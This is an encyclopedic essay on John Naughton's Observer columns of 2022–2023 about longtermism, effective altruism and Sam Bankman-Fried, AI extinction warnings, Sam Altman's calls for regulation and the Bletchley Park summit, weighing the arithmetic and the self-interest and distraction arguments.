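# John Naughton's Observer columns on longtermism, AI extinction warnings and AI hype

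## Who John Naughton is and which columns are in question

John Naughton (born 18 July 1946 in Ballina, County Mayo) is an Irish academic and journalist who writes the technology column of The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. He is emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University and a senior research fellow at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences, and Humanities in Cambridge. In December 2022 he wrote a column about longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time, calling it "a dangerous creed". Over the next twelve months he wrote repeatedly about artificial intelligence, mostly about chatbots, the companies behind them and the governments trying to regulate both.

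### Career

Naughton began as an electrical engineer working on systems modelling. In 1972 he became a lecturer in systems at the Open University, which teaches mainly by distance learning. He and Nigel Cross designed two versions of its foundation course in technology, which more than 50,000 students took, and in the 1990s he and two colleagues created the university's first major online course. He became a professor in 2002 and retired in 2011. He directs a programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge, that brings mid-career journalists to the university for a term, and he chairs the advisory board of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

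Alongside this work, Naughton wrote on science for the New Statesman in the early 1970s, reviewed television for The Listener and then, from 1987 to 1995, for The Observer, and later took on the paper's "Networker" column. So he came to AI as an engineer and a critic, not as a moral philosopher or a machine-learning researcher.

His own index of his work, *Essays, reviews and longer pieces*, has a great deal in it about the power of internet companies: Facebook, Google, Uber, surveillance as a business. In 2017 he introduced a project called "95 Theses about Technology" with an article on why the "church of tech" needed a Martin Luther. AI turns up well before ChatGPT. He reviewed Garry Kasparov's book on chess machines in 2017, and later *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. (The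 index dates that second review to October 2018, a year before the book came out, so it is probably a slip for 2019.)

### The column, the blog and the archive

Naughton also keeps a blog, Memex 1.1, which is also available by email. It came out every weekday in 2022 and three days a week by the middle of 2023. On the Monday after a column appears, he usually posts its title and a passage from it, often the opening, and tells readers to read the rest in the paper. He sometimes posts related material too. On Friday 9 December 2022 he told readers that his column that Sunday would be about ChatGPT and showed them a confident, wrong answer the chatbot had given to a homework question. Below his excerpt from the longtermism column, he linked to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the best-known longtermist book.

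Each archive page of the blog holds several editions and takes its heading from the latest one, so Naughton's 5 December 2022 entry on the longtermism column appears on a page headed *Tuesday 13 December, 2022*.

The blog is reliable for the columns' dates, titles and opening passages, but less reliable for their conclusions, because the excerpts stop early. It also mixes Naughton's own writing with long quotations from people he admires, which he may endorse in only two words. Those endorsements are evidence of what he thinks, but not claims he made in The Observer.

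Tortoise Media bought the Observer from Guardian News and Media, its owner for 32 years, after Naughton wrote these columns. The sale took effect in April 2025. Charlotte Tobitt reported in *Observer growth 'on plan' says co-CEO nine months after Tortoise takeover* that the Guardian still owns the Observer archive and that Tortoise can use a limited number of articles from it. The Guardian's website carried all Observer journalism before the sale, so it is the place to look for the columns of 2022 to 2024, though readers may mistake them for Guardian articles. The Observer's own website dates only from April 2025 and has had a paywall since that November.

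Naughton stayed with The Observer after Tortoise Media became its owner. Almost two years earlier, on the blog page *Wednesday 5 July, 2023*, he had called himself "a proud member" of Tortoise. A late November 2025 entry, on the page headed *Monday 1 December, 2025*, mentions his Observer column of the previous Sunday, about a failed antitrust case against Meta. In July 2026 his blog hosted a copy of The Observer's *The six principles of AI* (2026), an imaginary king's speech (the monarch's address setting out a British government's plans) for the politician Andy Burnham. Its first principle is that the democratic process must remain more powerful than the corporations that own and control the technology.

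### Longtermism, effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Longtermism developed largely within it. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, made the case for longtermism to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Naughton linked to a review of this book.

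The weaker form of longtermism holds that making the far future go well is one of the key moral priorities of our time, while the stronger form holds that it is the key priority. The argument is that future people matter morally, that there could be enormously many of them, and that some present choices affect whether they will live and how well. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will one day live if humanity survives the coming centuries, and that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation the project saves a million lives (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), more than most charities can hope to save. Critics answer that nobody knows either number, and some also deny that multiplying them shows what people ought to do.

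An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count under the second half of this definition, even if everybody survived it.

People can hold one of these ideas without the others. An effective altruist may give everything to malaria prevention and never think about the year 3000. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within twenty years can be alarmed without being a longtermist, since most of the people who would die are already alive. So an objection to longtermism, even a good one, does not by itself answer a warning about AI.

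### Present harms and extinction

People who worry about AI disagree over what to worry about first. Some put present harms first, meaning the damage AI systems and their makers do now, such as bias, misinformation, labour exploitation and concentrated power. They often add that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from these harms (the distraction argument). The argument has some force because attention is limited. A parliament passes few laws on technology in a decade, and ministers who spend their time on hypothetical machines have less of it for the systems already used to decide who gets a job or a loan. The complaint became much more common in 2023, after two open letters on the dangers of advanced AI attracted wide publicity that spring. Nature published an editorial with the same message that year.

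Others put extinction first because it would be final. A court or a regulator can correct a biased hiring system, though only after it has hurt people, but nobody could correct anything after extinction, so they think precautions have to come before the evidence is complete. The best-known expression of this concern is the extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence ranking the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Columbia Journalism Review reported that its signatories included the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This side can reply to the distraction argument that the two concerns often call for the same measures. For example, a duty to test a model before release could catch both bias and dangerous capabilities. The distraction argument depends on whether concern about extinction has in fact crowded out other concerns.

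The division into two camps is a simplification. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, sorts the participants by vocabulary. One faction describes the dangers in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of security or economics.

Naughton is closer to those who put present harms first, but he is less certain about the future of AI than some of his headlines suggest. In an entry on the page *Monday 18 December, 2023*, he used the sociologist Manuel Castells's phrase "informed bewilderment" to describe his state of mind on whether generative AI will lead to superintelligent machines. He was sceptical that simply extending the machine-learning approach would produce artificial general intelligence, but added that this was "just an opinion". On the blog page *Wednesday 29 November, 2023*, he recommended a satire in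 which AI systems hold a summit on the dangers of humans, and wrote that humans are currently far more dangerous than "intelligent" machines and pose "genuinely existential risks to their species". So he accepts that existential risks exist but doubts that software is the main source of them.

His entry of 26 November 2025 helps explain why he writes so much about companies when he writes about AI. He said he had for years thought of large corporations as "superintelligent machines", and he found much of the speculation about living under such machines fatuous because people in liberal democracies already do. He conceded that this is a metaphor, "with the usual upsides and downsides". The metaphor leaves open whether an artificial system could be dangerous in ways that a corporation, which still depends on the people in it, is not.

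### The columns

Most of the dates and titles here come from the blog, including the pages *Monday 14 August, 2023* and *Wednesday 6 December, 2023*. Those for the two book reviews and the article about Geoffrey Hinton come from Naughton's index. Some of the pieces are comment articles or reviews rather than instalments of the weekly column.

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 | "Longtermism: how good intentions and the rich created a dangerous creed" | Opens with Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
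| 11 December 2022 | "I wrote this column myself, but how long before a chatbot could…" | ChatGPT, then less than two weeks old |
| 7 May 2023 | "A race it might be impossible to stop" | Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, steps down from Google |
| 7 May 2023 | "Why the tech-equals-progress narrative must be challenged" | Review of *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson |
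| 2 July 2023 | "Chatbots: social media on steroids" | Machine-made text flooding the web |
| 13 August 2023 | "A tsunami of AI misinformation will shape next year's knife-edge elections" | AI and the elections of 2024 |
| 27 August 2023 | Review of *The Coming Wave* | A book by Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind |
| 5 November 2023 | "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are" | Joe Biden's executive order on AI and Rishi Sunak's safety summit at Bletchley Park |
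| 12 November 2023 | "The power of FOMO" | The investment firm Sequoia and its deleted tribute to Bankman-Fried (FOMO is the fear of missing out) |
| 19 November 2023 | "Sam Altman was the trusted face of AI. OpenAI though, is much more complex" | Altman's sudden dismissal and OpenAI's ownership structure |
| 19 November 2023 | "Taylorism 2.1 is coming to the workplace" | Algorithms as a means of controlling workers |
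| 3 December 2023 | "Europe's AI crackdown bends to tech lobbying" | The EU's AI law and its rules for the largest models |

The index has only two Observer entries for 2024, reviews of Marianna Spring's *Among the Trolls* and David Spiegelhalter's *The Art of Uncertainty*, and neither book is mainly about AI. But the index omits the weekly columns and the comment article on OpenAI, so he may have written about AI that year without it being listed. He was still following the subject. On the page headed *Friday 26 April, 2024*, he recommended a talk in which Suleyman proposes that people think of AI as a new "digital species". Naughton thought the metaphor useful but complained about the "boosterish tech pretence" that machine learning is somehow weightless in its effects on society and the environment.

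### Columns by Kenan Malik

Kenan Malik, another Observer columnist, wrote on the same subjects in the same period, and his columns are easy to mistake for Naughton's. Malik republishes them on his blog, Pandaemonium, under titles that differ from the newspaper's headlines.

Four columns matter here. Malik's column of 11 June 2023 ran in the paper as "Fantasy fears about AI are obscuring how we already abuse machine intelligence" and on the blog Pandaemonium as *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (2023). It opens with Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man whom police in Georgia arrested for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The column is about the habit of blaming machines for decisions people make. On 8 October 2023, Malik wrote about effective altruism.

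Malik's column of 26 November 2023, on Pandaemonium as *Artificial intelligence and human exploitation* (2023), is the most likely to be mistaken for one of Naughton's. Its newspaper headline was a call to worry about "the people who control" AI, and it appeared three weeks after Naughton's headline about "the corporations that control it". The column also begins with the sacking and rehiring of Altman at OpenAI, which Naughton had written about the Sunday before. Naughton's own column that day was about preserving digital records, so any reference to an Observer column of 26 November on who controls AI is to Malik's.

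The Observer printed Pandaemonium's *Fear of democracy as fear of technology* (2024) on 10 March 2024 under the headline "Elon Musk v OpenAI: tech giants are ...". That headline summarises the self-interest argument, that AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings serve their business. None of the Naughton titles from 2022 and 2023 states this as directly.

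## The December 2022 column on longtermism

Naughton's column of 4 December 2022, "Longtermism: how good intentions and the rich created a dangerous creed", begins with a photograph of Tony Blair and Bill Clinton on a panel in the Bahamas with Sam Bankman-Fried, who is wearing a T-shirt, baggy shorts and trainers. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had paid for the event that April. Naughton attributes Blair and Clinton's obvious pleasure at being there to the "aphrodisiac effect of great wealth", since their host was apparently worth $32bn. (Investors had put that value on FTX; Bankman-Fried's own fortune was smaller.) A partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that had backed Google and PayPal, gushed about Bankman-Fried, and the firm thought FTX "Goldilocks-perfect". Soon afterwards FTX was effectively bankrupt, and Naughton likens its bookkeeping to that of a student fraternity.

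This account of the column is based on its title, those three opening paragraphs and the notes Naughton posted that week, all on the blog page *Tuesday 13 December, 2022*. The opening is about money and the people it impresses. Longtermism appears only in the title, where Naughton (or an editor, since editors usually write newspaper headlines) acknowledges the good intentions behind it, but blames the rich and calls the result dangerous.

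The notes contain more about the philosophy. Naughton linked to Scott Alexander's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and the next day he linked to the second of the philosopher Eric Schliesser's essays attacking the book on the group blog Crooked Timber. He copied out a reader's comment on the essay and added "Spot on".

No direct reply to the column has been found on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), on the related site LessWrong or in published letters. The writers below address the same arguments without mentioning Naughton.

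### The arithmetic

MacAskill begins with an example, which Alexander's *Book Review* (2022) retells. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and a barefoot child will one day cut herself on the pieces. Most people think the hiker should pick up the pieces, whether the child comes along next year or in a thousand years. If so, distance in time does not cancel an obligation, and the next question is how many people will live in the future.

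One common estimate is 80 trillion. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have used up roughly 300,000 of them. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 70 years, there are about 114 million births a year, which over the remaining 700,000 years comes to 80 trillion people. Put that figure in place of the trillion people in the earlier example, with the same one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction:

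80 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 80 million expected lives

"Expected" means an average over many such gambles. Almost every time, the project changes nothing.

If only people alive today count, the same project saves 8,000 expected lives (8 billion divided by a million). The difference matters when money is short. Say the project costs $1bn and a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000. The project then costs $125,000 per life, and the charity is much the better buy. Including future people brings the project's cost down to $12.50 per life, which makes the charity look like a waste of money.

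Alexander doubts that the two ways of counting often lead to different advice. He points out that the typical pandemic project with longtermist funding aims to prevent outbreaks in the next 10 to 30 years, which could kill people alive now. He is right about projects that cut the risk a lot for the money. If the same $1bn lowered the risk by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation, at $1,250 each, and the case for spending it would not depend on people in the distant future. Longtermism changes the advice when the reduction in risk is small or expensive.

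He also rejects a premise of the calculation, that creating a happy person is good in itself. His objection is an old puzzle called the repugnant conclusion. Start with 5 billion people at happiness 100, where zero means not caring whether one lives or dies. Add 5 billion more at 80, on another planet and at nobody's expense, which seems harmless. Then level everybody at 95, which seems fair and raises the average from 90. Keep going and the population grows while happiness sinks, until an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living, and every step looked like an improvement. (Alexander stops at a trillion people with happiness 0.01, which is too few. At that level it takes more than 50 trillion people to beat the total happiness of the first world.)

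MacAskill accepts this. He and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that a theory can lead to the repugnant conclusion and still be right. Alexander would rather reject the first step: "Just don't create new people!" Taken strictly, this reduces the 80 million back to 8,000, though he still thinks extinction would be "extra bad". He admits that his position is also awkward, because nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child who will suffer all its life, and he would have to say that misery counts against creating someone but happiness doesn't count in favour.

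Other critics dispute the one-in-a-million probability. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that the sources of MacAskill's probabilities are often opaque and that some of his data seem to come "out of thin air". If a probability is made up, so is any result calculated from it. Alexander suggests in MacAskill's defence that the chance of affecting the far future is more like 1% than a vanishing fraction, so nobody is using a huge payoff to hide hopeless odds, although the 1% is also a guess.

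Effective altruists themselves disagree about this part. The journalist Kelsey Piper talked to people in the movement who work on cash transfers, clean water and vaccines. In *What We Owe The Future*, her review of the book, Piper (2022) writes that hardly anyone disputes that the future could be vast or that people should try to shape it "if possible". The disagreement is about whether it is possible.

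### Whether the future will set

The comment that Naughton liked, signed Alex SL, is about the same difficulty. It starts from MacAskill's comparison of history to molten glass, in which society can take many shapes now but may eventually cool and set. Alex SL thinks longtermists have to believe this. If people hundreds of years from now will be as free to change the world as people are today, they can undo whatever today's philosophers and billionaires achieve. Longtermists who admitted that would also have to admit that their influence on the distant future is tiny. Alex SL calls the belief "motivated reasoning", because it makes longtermists important now and helps bring in donations for groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI.

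The argument about later generations is good. If each century brings a 10% chance that somebody reverses a reform, the reform lasts about ten centuries on average, which is a long time but far short of millions of years. The argument about motives is weaker, because a belief can be convenient and still be true.

Schliesser discussed the molten glass metaphor himself the day after Naughton's column appeared. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became rigid. Schliesser replies that historians also call it the Warring States period and that rival ideas flourish where there is no empire, so anyone who values variety should ask which institutions prevent empires. MacAskill expects AI to end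 this malleability by keeping one set of values in power for millions of years. But a paper he cites assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers first agree to create an institution that can defend itself against everyone else, which Schliesser thinks amounts to assuming world peace.

He adds that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest, which puts anyone who wants to lock in values on "team evil". That is a little unfair to MacAskill, who by Alexander's account wants countries to try different systems first. But MacAskill also wants the good discoveries promoted before values are locked in, and Schliesser asks who gave him and his movement the authority to legislate for the future.

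None of this applies to extinction, which no later generation can reverse. MacAskill uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a war that kills 9 billion of the world's 10 billion people, and a war that kills all 10 billion. Although the step from peace to the smaller war adds the most deaths, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the second also prevents all later generations from being born. Longtermists who hope to set society's values permanently do need a theory about cooling glass, but Alex SL is wrong that all longtermists need one, because someone who works only on preventing extinction does not.

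People who survive this century also have to survive the next, and if the risk of extinction never goes away, humanity's expected future is much shorter than 700,000 years. With a constant 1% risk per century, it is about 100 centuries; at 10%, it is about ten. The table applies this to the $1bn project. The last row uses the population in Alexander's review, 50 quadrillion people over 500 million years.

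| Assumption | People at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8 billion | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% extinction risk every century | about 114 billion | about 114,000 | about $8,800 |
| 1% extinction risk every century | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 million | about $900 |
| 700,000 more years | 80 trillion | 80 million | $12.50 |
| 500 million more years | 50 quadrillion | 50 billion | 2 cents |

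The project does better than the $5,000 malaria charity if the risk is 1% a century, but worse if it is 10%. The more dangerous the future is, the less there is to gain by surviving the present. The largest figures are possible only if the danger is serious now and nearly disappears later. Many longtermists believe this, and Alexander mentions several of their names for the idea, including "the precipice" and "the hinge of history". Longtermists don't need to believe that values will soon become fixed, but their largest figures depend on the belief that the danger will soon pass, so a weaker version of Alex SL's complaint still holds.

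It is also hard to kill everybody. MacAskill thinks some people would probably survive a nuclear war or a plague, perhaps in New Zealand. Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) opens with a passage in which MacAskill doubts that even seven to ten degrees of warming would lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. This leaves a short list of dangers that could kill everyone, and for some of them nobody knows which precautions would help. A reader called DK2, commenting on Schliesser's third essay, gives the example of superintelligent AI. Keeping it under strict human control might save humanity, or might give a terrible weapon to whichever government controls it. Blocking the technology everywhere might require a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

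If a precaution is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. If it has a 50.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 49.5% chance of raising it, the expected benefit is 800,000 lives rather than the 80 million.

DK2 also asked readers to imagine a ruler in the year 1000 trying to make people in our own time happier. Another reader, Gavin, suggested that founding the University of Bologna, a little later, might count as a long-lasting good. DK2 replied that if longtermism means no more than that, it is trivial. The example does count against Alex SL's argument, though. Successive generations could have closed the university but chose to keep it open, which is why it lasted.

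### Bankman-Fried and the argument from donors

When Naughton wrote, no court had ruled on what happened at FTX. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge's rulings had left him "hamstrung", according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported.

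Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement went beyond donations. When he was a student, MacAskill urged him to earn as much as he could and give it away, and MacAskill later became an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, FTX's grant-making body. Naughton therefore had good reason to open a column on longtermism with Bankman-Fried, though what the fraud proves about longtermism is a separate question.

Who pays for books about longtermism has no bearing on its arithmetic about the number of future people. Bankman-Fried's generation of rich donors did not invent the idea either, since Parfit published his argument about extinction in 1984, eight years before Bankman-Fried was born. The headline is easier to defend if it means that the rich made longtermism famous. Alexander, who is friendly to the movement, describes the launch of MacAskill's book as a well-funded publicity campaign in which the movement's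 leaders asked everyone to order copies months ahead. Peter Dorman, commenting on Schliesser's third essay, suspects that "very generous sponsorship" explains some of the attention. He thinks longtermism suits rich people because they can feel benevolent without questioning the institutions that made them rich. Schliesser cannot rule out the influence of donors but prefers to blame the economic growth models that MacAskill relies on.

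The charge that the philosophy encouraged the fraud is more serious. Effective altruism leans towards consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, and a person who believes he is saving millions of future lives may not worry much about other people's deposits. MacAskill responded within days of the collapse. The New Republic reported that he condemned Bankman-Fried and posted passages from his book, which say that the ends do not always justify the means and that it is "particularly important to avoid doing harm". This is a fair answer to anybody who thinks the book excuses fraud, but it does less to explain why a reader who accepts the arithmetic should follow such a rule when 80 million lives are at stake.

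The New Republic's critic thought the statement avoided more basic ethical questions about capitalism. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) takes this criticism further. Crary accepts the usual complaint that longtermism flatters its donors and ignores where their money came from, but calls that complaint "desperately incomplete" because she thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of the philosophy itself. If she is right, replacing Bankman-Fried with an honest billionaire would not fix the problem. But her objection would stand even if FTX had never failed, so the fraud adds little to it.

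The fraud is much better evidence about how the movement was run. A group of staff left Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in 2018 after a dispute with him. According to a Time magazine account cited by a commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), the staff accused him in a document of "misreporting numbers" and said they did not trust him to meet investors alone. MacAskill says he heard about the dispute only afterwards and did not know which side was right.

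In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein blames "epistemic hubris", meaning too much confidence in one's own judgement and too little use of experts. Stein thinks MacAskill deserves criticism, but not very harsh criticism, since investors made the same mistake. Sequoia, one of Naughton's examples, is a good illustration. But colleagues who had worked with Bankman-Fried had warned people close to effective altruism about his character, and those warnings should have counted for more than his reputation with investors.

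MacAskill then said very little for a long time. In November 2023 the New Statesman (2023) called him "conspicuously quiet" and noted that he had declined an interview. The following year he explained that his own lawyers had told him not to speak. He had an article ready by March 2023, but Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Mintz said it might resign if he published, because his account could influence other witnesses. The investigation ended that December, and he recorded two podcasts in March 2024.

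Readers of his post disagreed about what the movement should admit. One, with 20 years' experience in a multinational, thought the lawyers were right and that effective altruists should present themselves as victims of Bankman-Fried, because any apology would make them look guilty. Another replied that the movement had contributed staff, money, good publicity and an ideology to FTX. He calculated that effective altruists, about one millionth of the world's population, had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure depends heavily on one enormous case, but his list of contributions does not. A third doubted that outsiders would believe the movement's claim to be innocent. He pointed out that most charities have to satisfy a range of donors after a scandal, whereas Effective Ventures had only one donor that really mattered, and it was practically an insider.

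## Companies that warn of catastrophe: the 2023 columns on OpenAI and regulation

Five months after his column about Bankman-Fried, Naughton wrote about Sam Altman, another young executive whom politicians liked to meet. Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appeared before a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023. He told the senators that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful AI, and that people were anxious about how the technology could change their lives, adding, "We are too" (O'Brien, 2023). He proposed a new agency that would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the US communications regulator, described this as part of a mounting "drum beat" of AI executives asking the government to regulate them.

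### Altman's request for rules

Naughton's column of 21 May had the headline "When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up". Naughton thought Congress had reversed Marx's joke that history happens first as tragedy and then as farce. The farce was an earlier hearing at which the head of Meta had to explain to a senator that his company made money from advertising. The tragedy was senators questioning Altman. Naughton defined tragedy as a disaster you can see coming but can't stop, a definition he got from one of his children, who was revising for a classics exam.

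Some observers were impressed that a technology boss wanted regulation. Naughton counted himself among the "less charitable observers", who had two other explanations. The extract Naughton (2023) posted in *Monday 22 May, 2023* ends before he gives them, but he added a link to "When a Business Pleads to be Regulated", an essay by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive.

Many people suspected that month that Altman wanted protection from competitors. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* expresses this idea in its title, using business slang for whatever keeps rivals away from a profitable company. Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing "historic" because he could not recall executives pleading for regulation, but Techdirt pointed out that they often do. Mark Zuckerberg had asked for new internet rules in 2019, and Bankman-Fried had lobbied in 2022 for a law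 on cryptocurrency exchanges.

Whether a licence would protect established companies from competition depends on who needs one. Suppose it costs $20m a year in tests and lawyers, which a company with $1bn in revenue could easily afford but a start-up with $10m could not. But Altman proposed licences only for models above some level of capability, which few start-ups can afford to build anyway. Naughton wrote in a later column that a single Nvidia H100 board, a key part of the hardware, cost £26,000 and that a respectable system needed thousands of them. Five thousand would cost £130m. Licensing was a greater threat to rivals that gave their models away, as Meta did with Llama, because a regulator might refuse to license something that anyone can download and alter.

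Altman's support for regulation also had limits. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat two days later. He wanted America to license models above a threshold he did not specify, while the European draft covered models OpenAI was already selling.

Naughton had his own reasons to distrust this kind of regulation. On the day of the hearing, he blogged about Ireland's data protection commission, which has to police the big American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. He compared this to "putting a mouse in charge of a group of angry panthers". The entry, on the page *Friday 26 May, 2023*, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who complained that a European board overturned 75% of the Irish regulator's judgments and that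 the regulator ended 83% of its cases with an "amicable resolution". Naughton suspected that Irish governments tolerated this because they depended on the companies' taxes. An AI licensing agency could be similarly weak, especially if the companies helped to design it, and Altman had offered the senators that kind of partnership.

### The extinction statement and the self-interest argument

The extinction statement followed two weeks after the hearing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put two groups of signatories at the top: eminent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the leaders, including Altman, of the major companies building the technology that the statement warned about.

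Three weeks later Naughton recommended "Techno-Narcissism", an essay by the business professor Scott Galloway, and said it was about "the nauseating hypocrisy of the AI-bros". Galloway thinks doom-laden talk helps AI developers in several ways. It gets them attention, since no reporter ignores an engineer who has invented something that could destroy the world. It encourages governments to suppress young competitors, and Galloway quotes the antitrust scholar Tim Wu's remark that licensing is "the death of competition in most places". It also makes future damage look like an inevitable result of progress rather than of anybody's decisions. Naughton commented "Spot on" (*Wednesday 5 July, 2023*).

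In November he recommended a talk by the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who goes further and says that very rich people are manipulating investment markets with "shadow puppets" that they half remember from the novels of their teens. Naughton called this "Great stuff" but did not make the accusation himself.

The self-interest argument has four steps:

1. Warnings of extinction bring AI companies publicity, investment and rules that hold back their competitors.
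2. Companies tend to say things that bring them such benefits.
3. So the benefits explain why these companies issue the warnings.
4. So the danger is not serious.

The third step is plausible, although the first two don't prove it. The fourth does not follow. A man who sells burglar alarms has a motive to exaggerate the number of burglaries, so his word is poor evidence, but people can't work out the real number from his motive. They need the crime figures for that.

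Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. If AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not it was, their warnings give him no reason to change that estimate. Hinton's case is different because he gave up his job. Naughton (2023) wrote in *Careful what you wish for* in May 2023 that Hinton was leaving Google after ten years so that he could express his fears freely. If an expert is four times as likely to do that when the danger is serious, the estimate should rise to about 31%. The factor of four is invented, and an expert can be sincere and wrong, but a warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it than when he benefits from it.

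Most of the people who signed the statement were academics, who had no AI company to protect. One could find a motive for them too, because a professor can sign a sentence about extinction and carry on as before, but may have to change his research if he admits that it contributes to some smaller harm. But if a discreditable motive can be found for everybody, motives can't help anyone decide whom to believe.

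The signatories did not all mean the same thing, either. Two days after the statement came out, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. But he expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says we will have annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, before any belligerent ones.

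Naughton also questioned the motives of AI optimists. In June 2023 he called the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written an essay titled "Why AI Will Save the World", Dr Pangloss. He advised readers to take Andreessen with "a barrowload of salt", partly because his firm had "a lot of skin in the game". In the essay, Andreessen, who would profit from fewer rules, makes a similar argument about some AI executives, accusing them of wanting regulation in order to keep out competitors. AI either poses a serious risk of extinction or it doesn't, so one side must be right about that despite its financial interest.

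Naughton's own blog contains some evidence that Altman was sincere in his warnings. On 27 November 2023 Naughton wrote that Microsoft had installed Altman to produce superintelligent machines "while all the while bleating about their dangers". He then quoted from a 2016 New Yorker profile in which Altman says he prepares for disasters. Altman's friends, when drunk, liked to discuss how the world might end, and an attack by AI was one of the popular scenarios. Altman had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Naughton did not find this reassuring, but it weakens the argument that Altman's warnings were self-interested, because in 2016 OpenAI had no product to sell and no market to defend. The profile better supports a different complaint, that Altman believed in the danger and went ahead anyway.

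### Bletchley Park and the distraction argument

Naughton made the distraction argument in his own words on 1 November 2023, the day Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park. On the page *Wednesday 22 November, 2023* he says governments and technology companies are obsessed with speculative existential risks. He calls this "a diversionary tactic" that lets both avoid the "actual and real harms" AI already causes.

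Naughton introduced "Boogeyman Diplomacy", a blog post by the machine learning expert Neil Lawrence. Lawrence once had a pile of rubbish behind his garage that might have contained rats or asbestos. An asbestos-breathing rat would have been more frightening than either, but the right response would still have been to deal with the rats and the asbestos. Lawrence thinks the AI bogeyman similarly combines two ordinary problems: a few companies control access to information, and computers make decisions about people. Regulators were already working on both.

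Set out in steps, the distraction argument is:

1. Governments can deal with only a few dangers of AI at a time.
2. Talk of extinction takes their attention away from present harms.
3. Present harms are certain, and extinction is speculative.
4. So governments should pay less attention to extinction.

The second step is a claim about what governments do, and the week of the summit is a reasonable test of it. In his column of 5 November, Naughton contrasted Sunak's "lofty" declarations with the executive order Joe Biden had just signed. The order, about 20,000 words long, directed federal agencies to write guidance on AI in criminal justice, education, healthcare, housing and work, with an emphasis on civil rights. Naughton thought the order and the summit both had "a whiff of moral panic" about them. But the order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests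 to the government, so at the height of the extinction debate the American government acted on both kinds of danger in one document. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

Britain fits the argument better. Sunak's government said it would not rush to regulate, and the main thing it created was an institute to test the most advanced models. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley does mention bias and privacy, but it is not binding.

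The third step is also less secure than it looks. *AI Risks* warns against letting apocalyptic predictions "smother the momentum" for guardrails, and lists present-day concerns, such as hiring systems that give lower ratings to feminine-sounding résumés. But the last item is killer robots, which the paper expects "someday". Naughton has a similar difficulty. Under the heading "The biggest risk posed by runaway AI isn't speculative", he argues that badly managed AI will undermine democracy, because stable democracies need a stable middle class. He quotes the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar, who cites an estimate that AI will change at least some of the tasks of 80% of American workers and asks who will share in the gains. He may well be right, but he is forecasting changes in jobs, then incomes, then politics, and each stage is uncertain.

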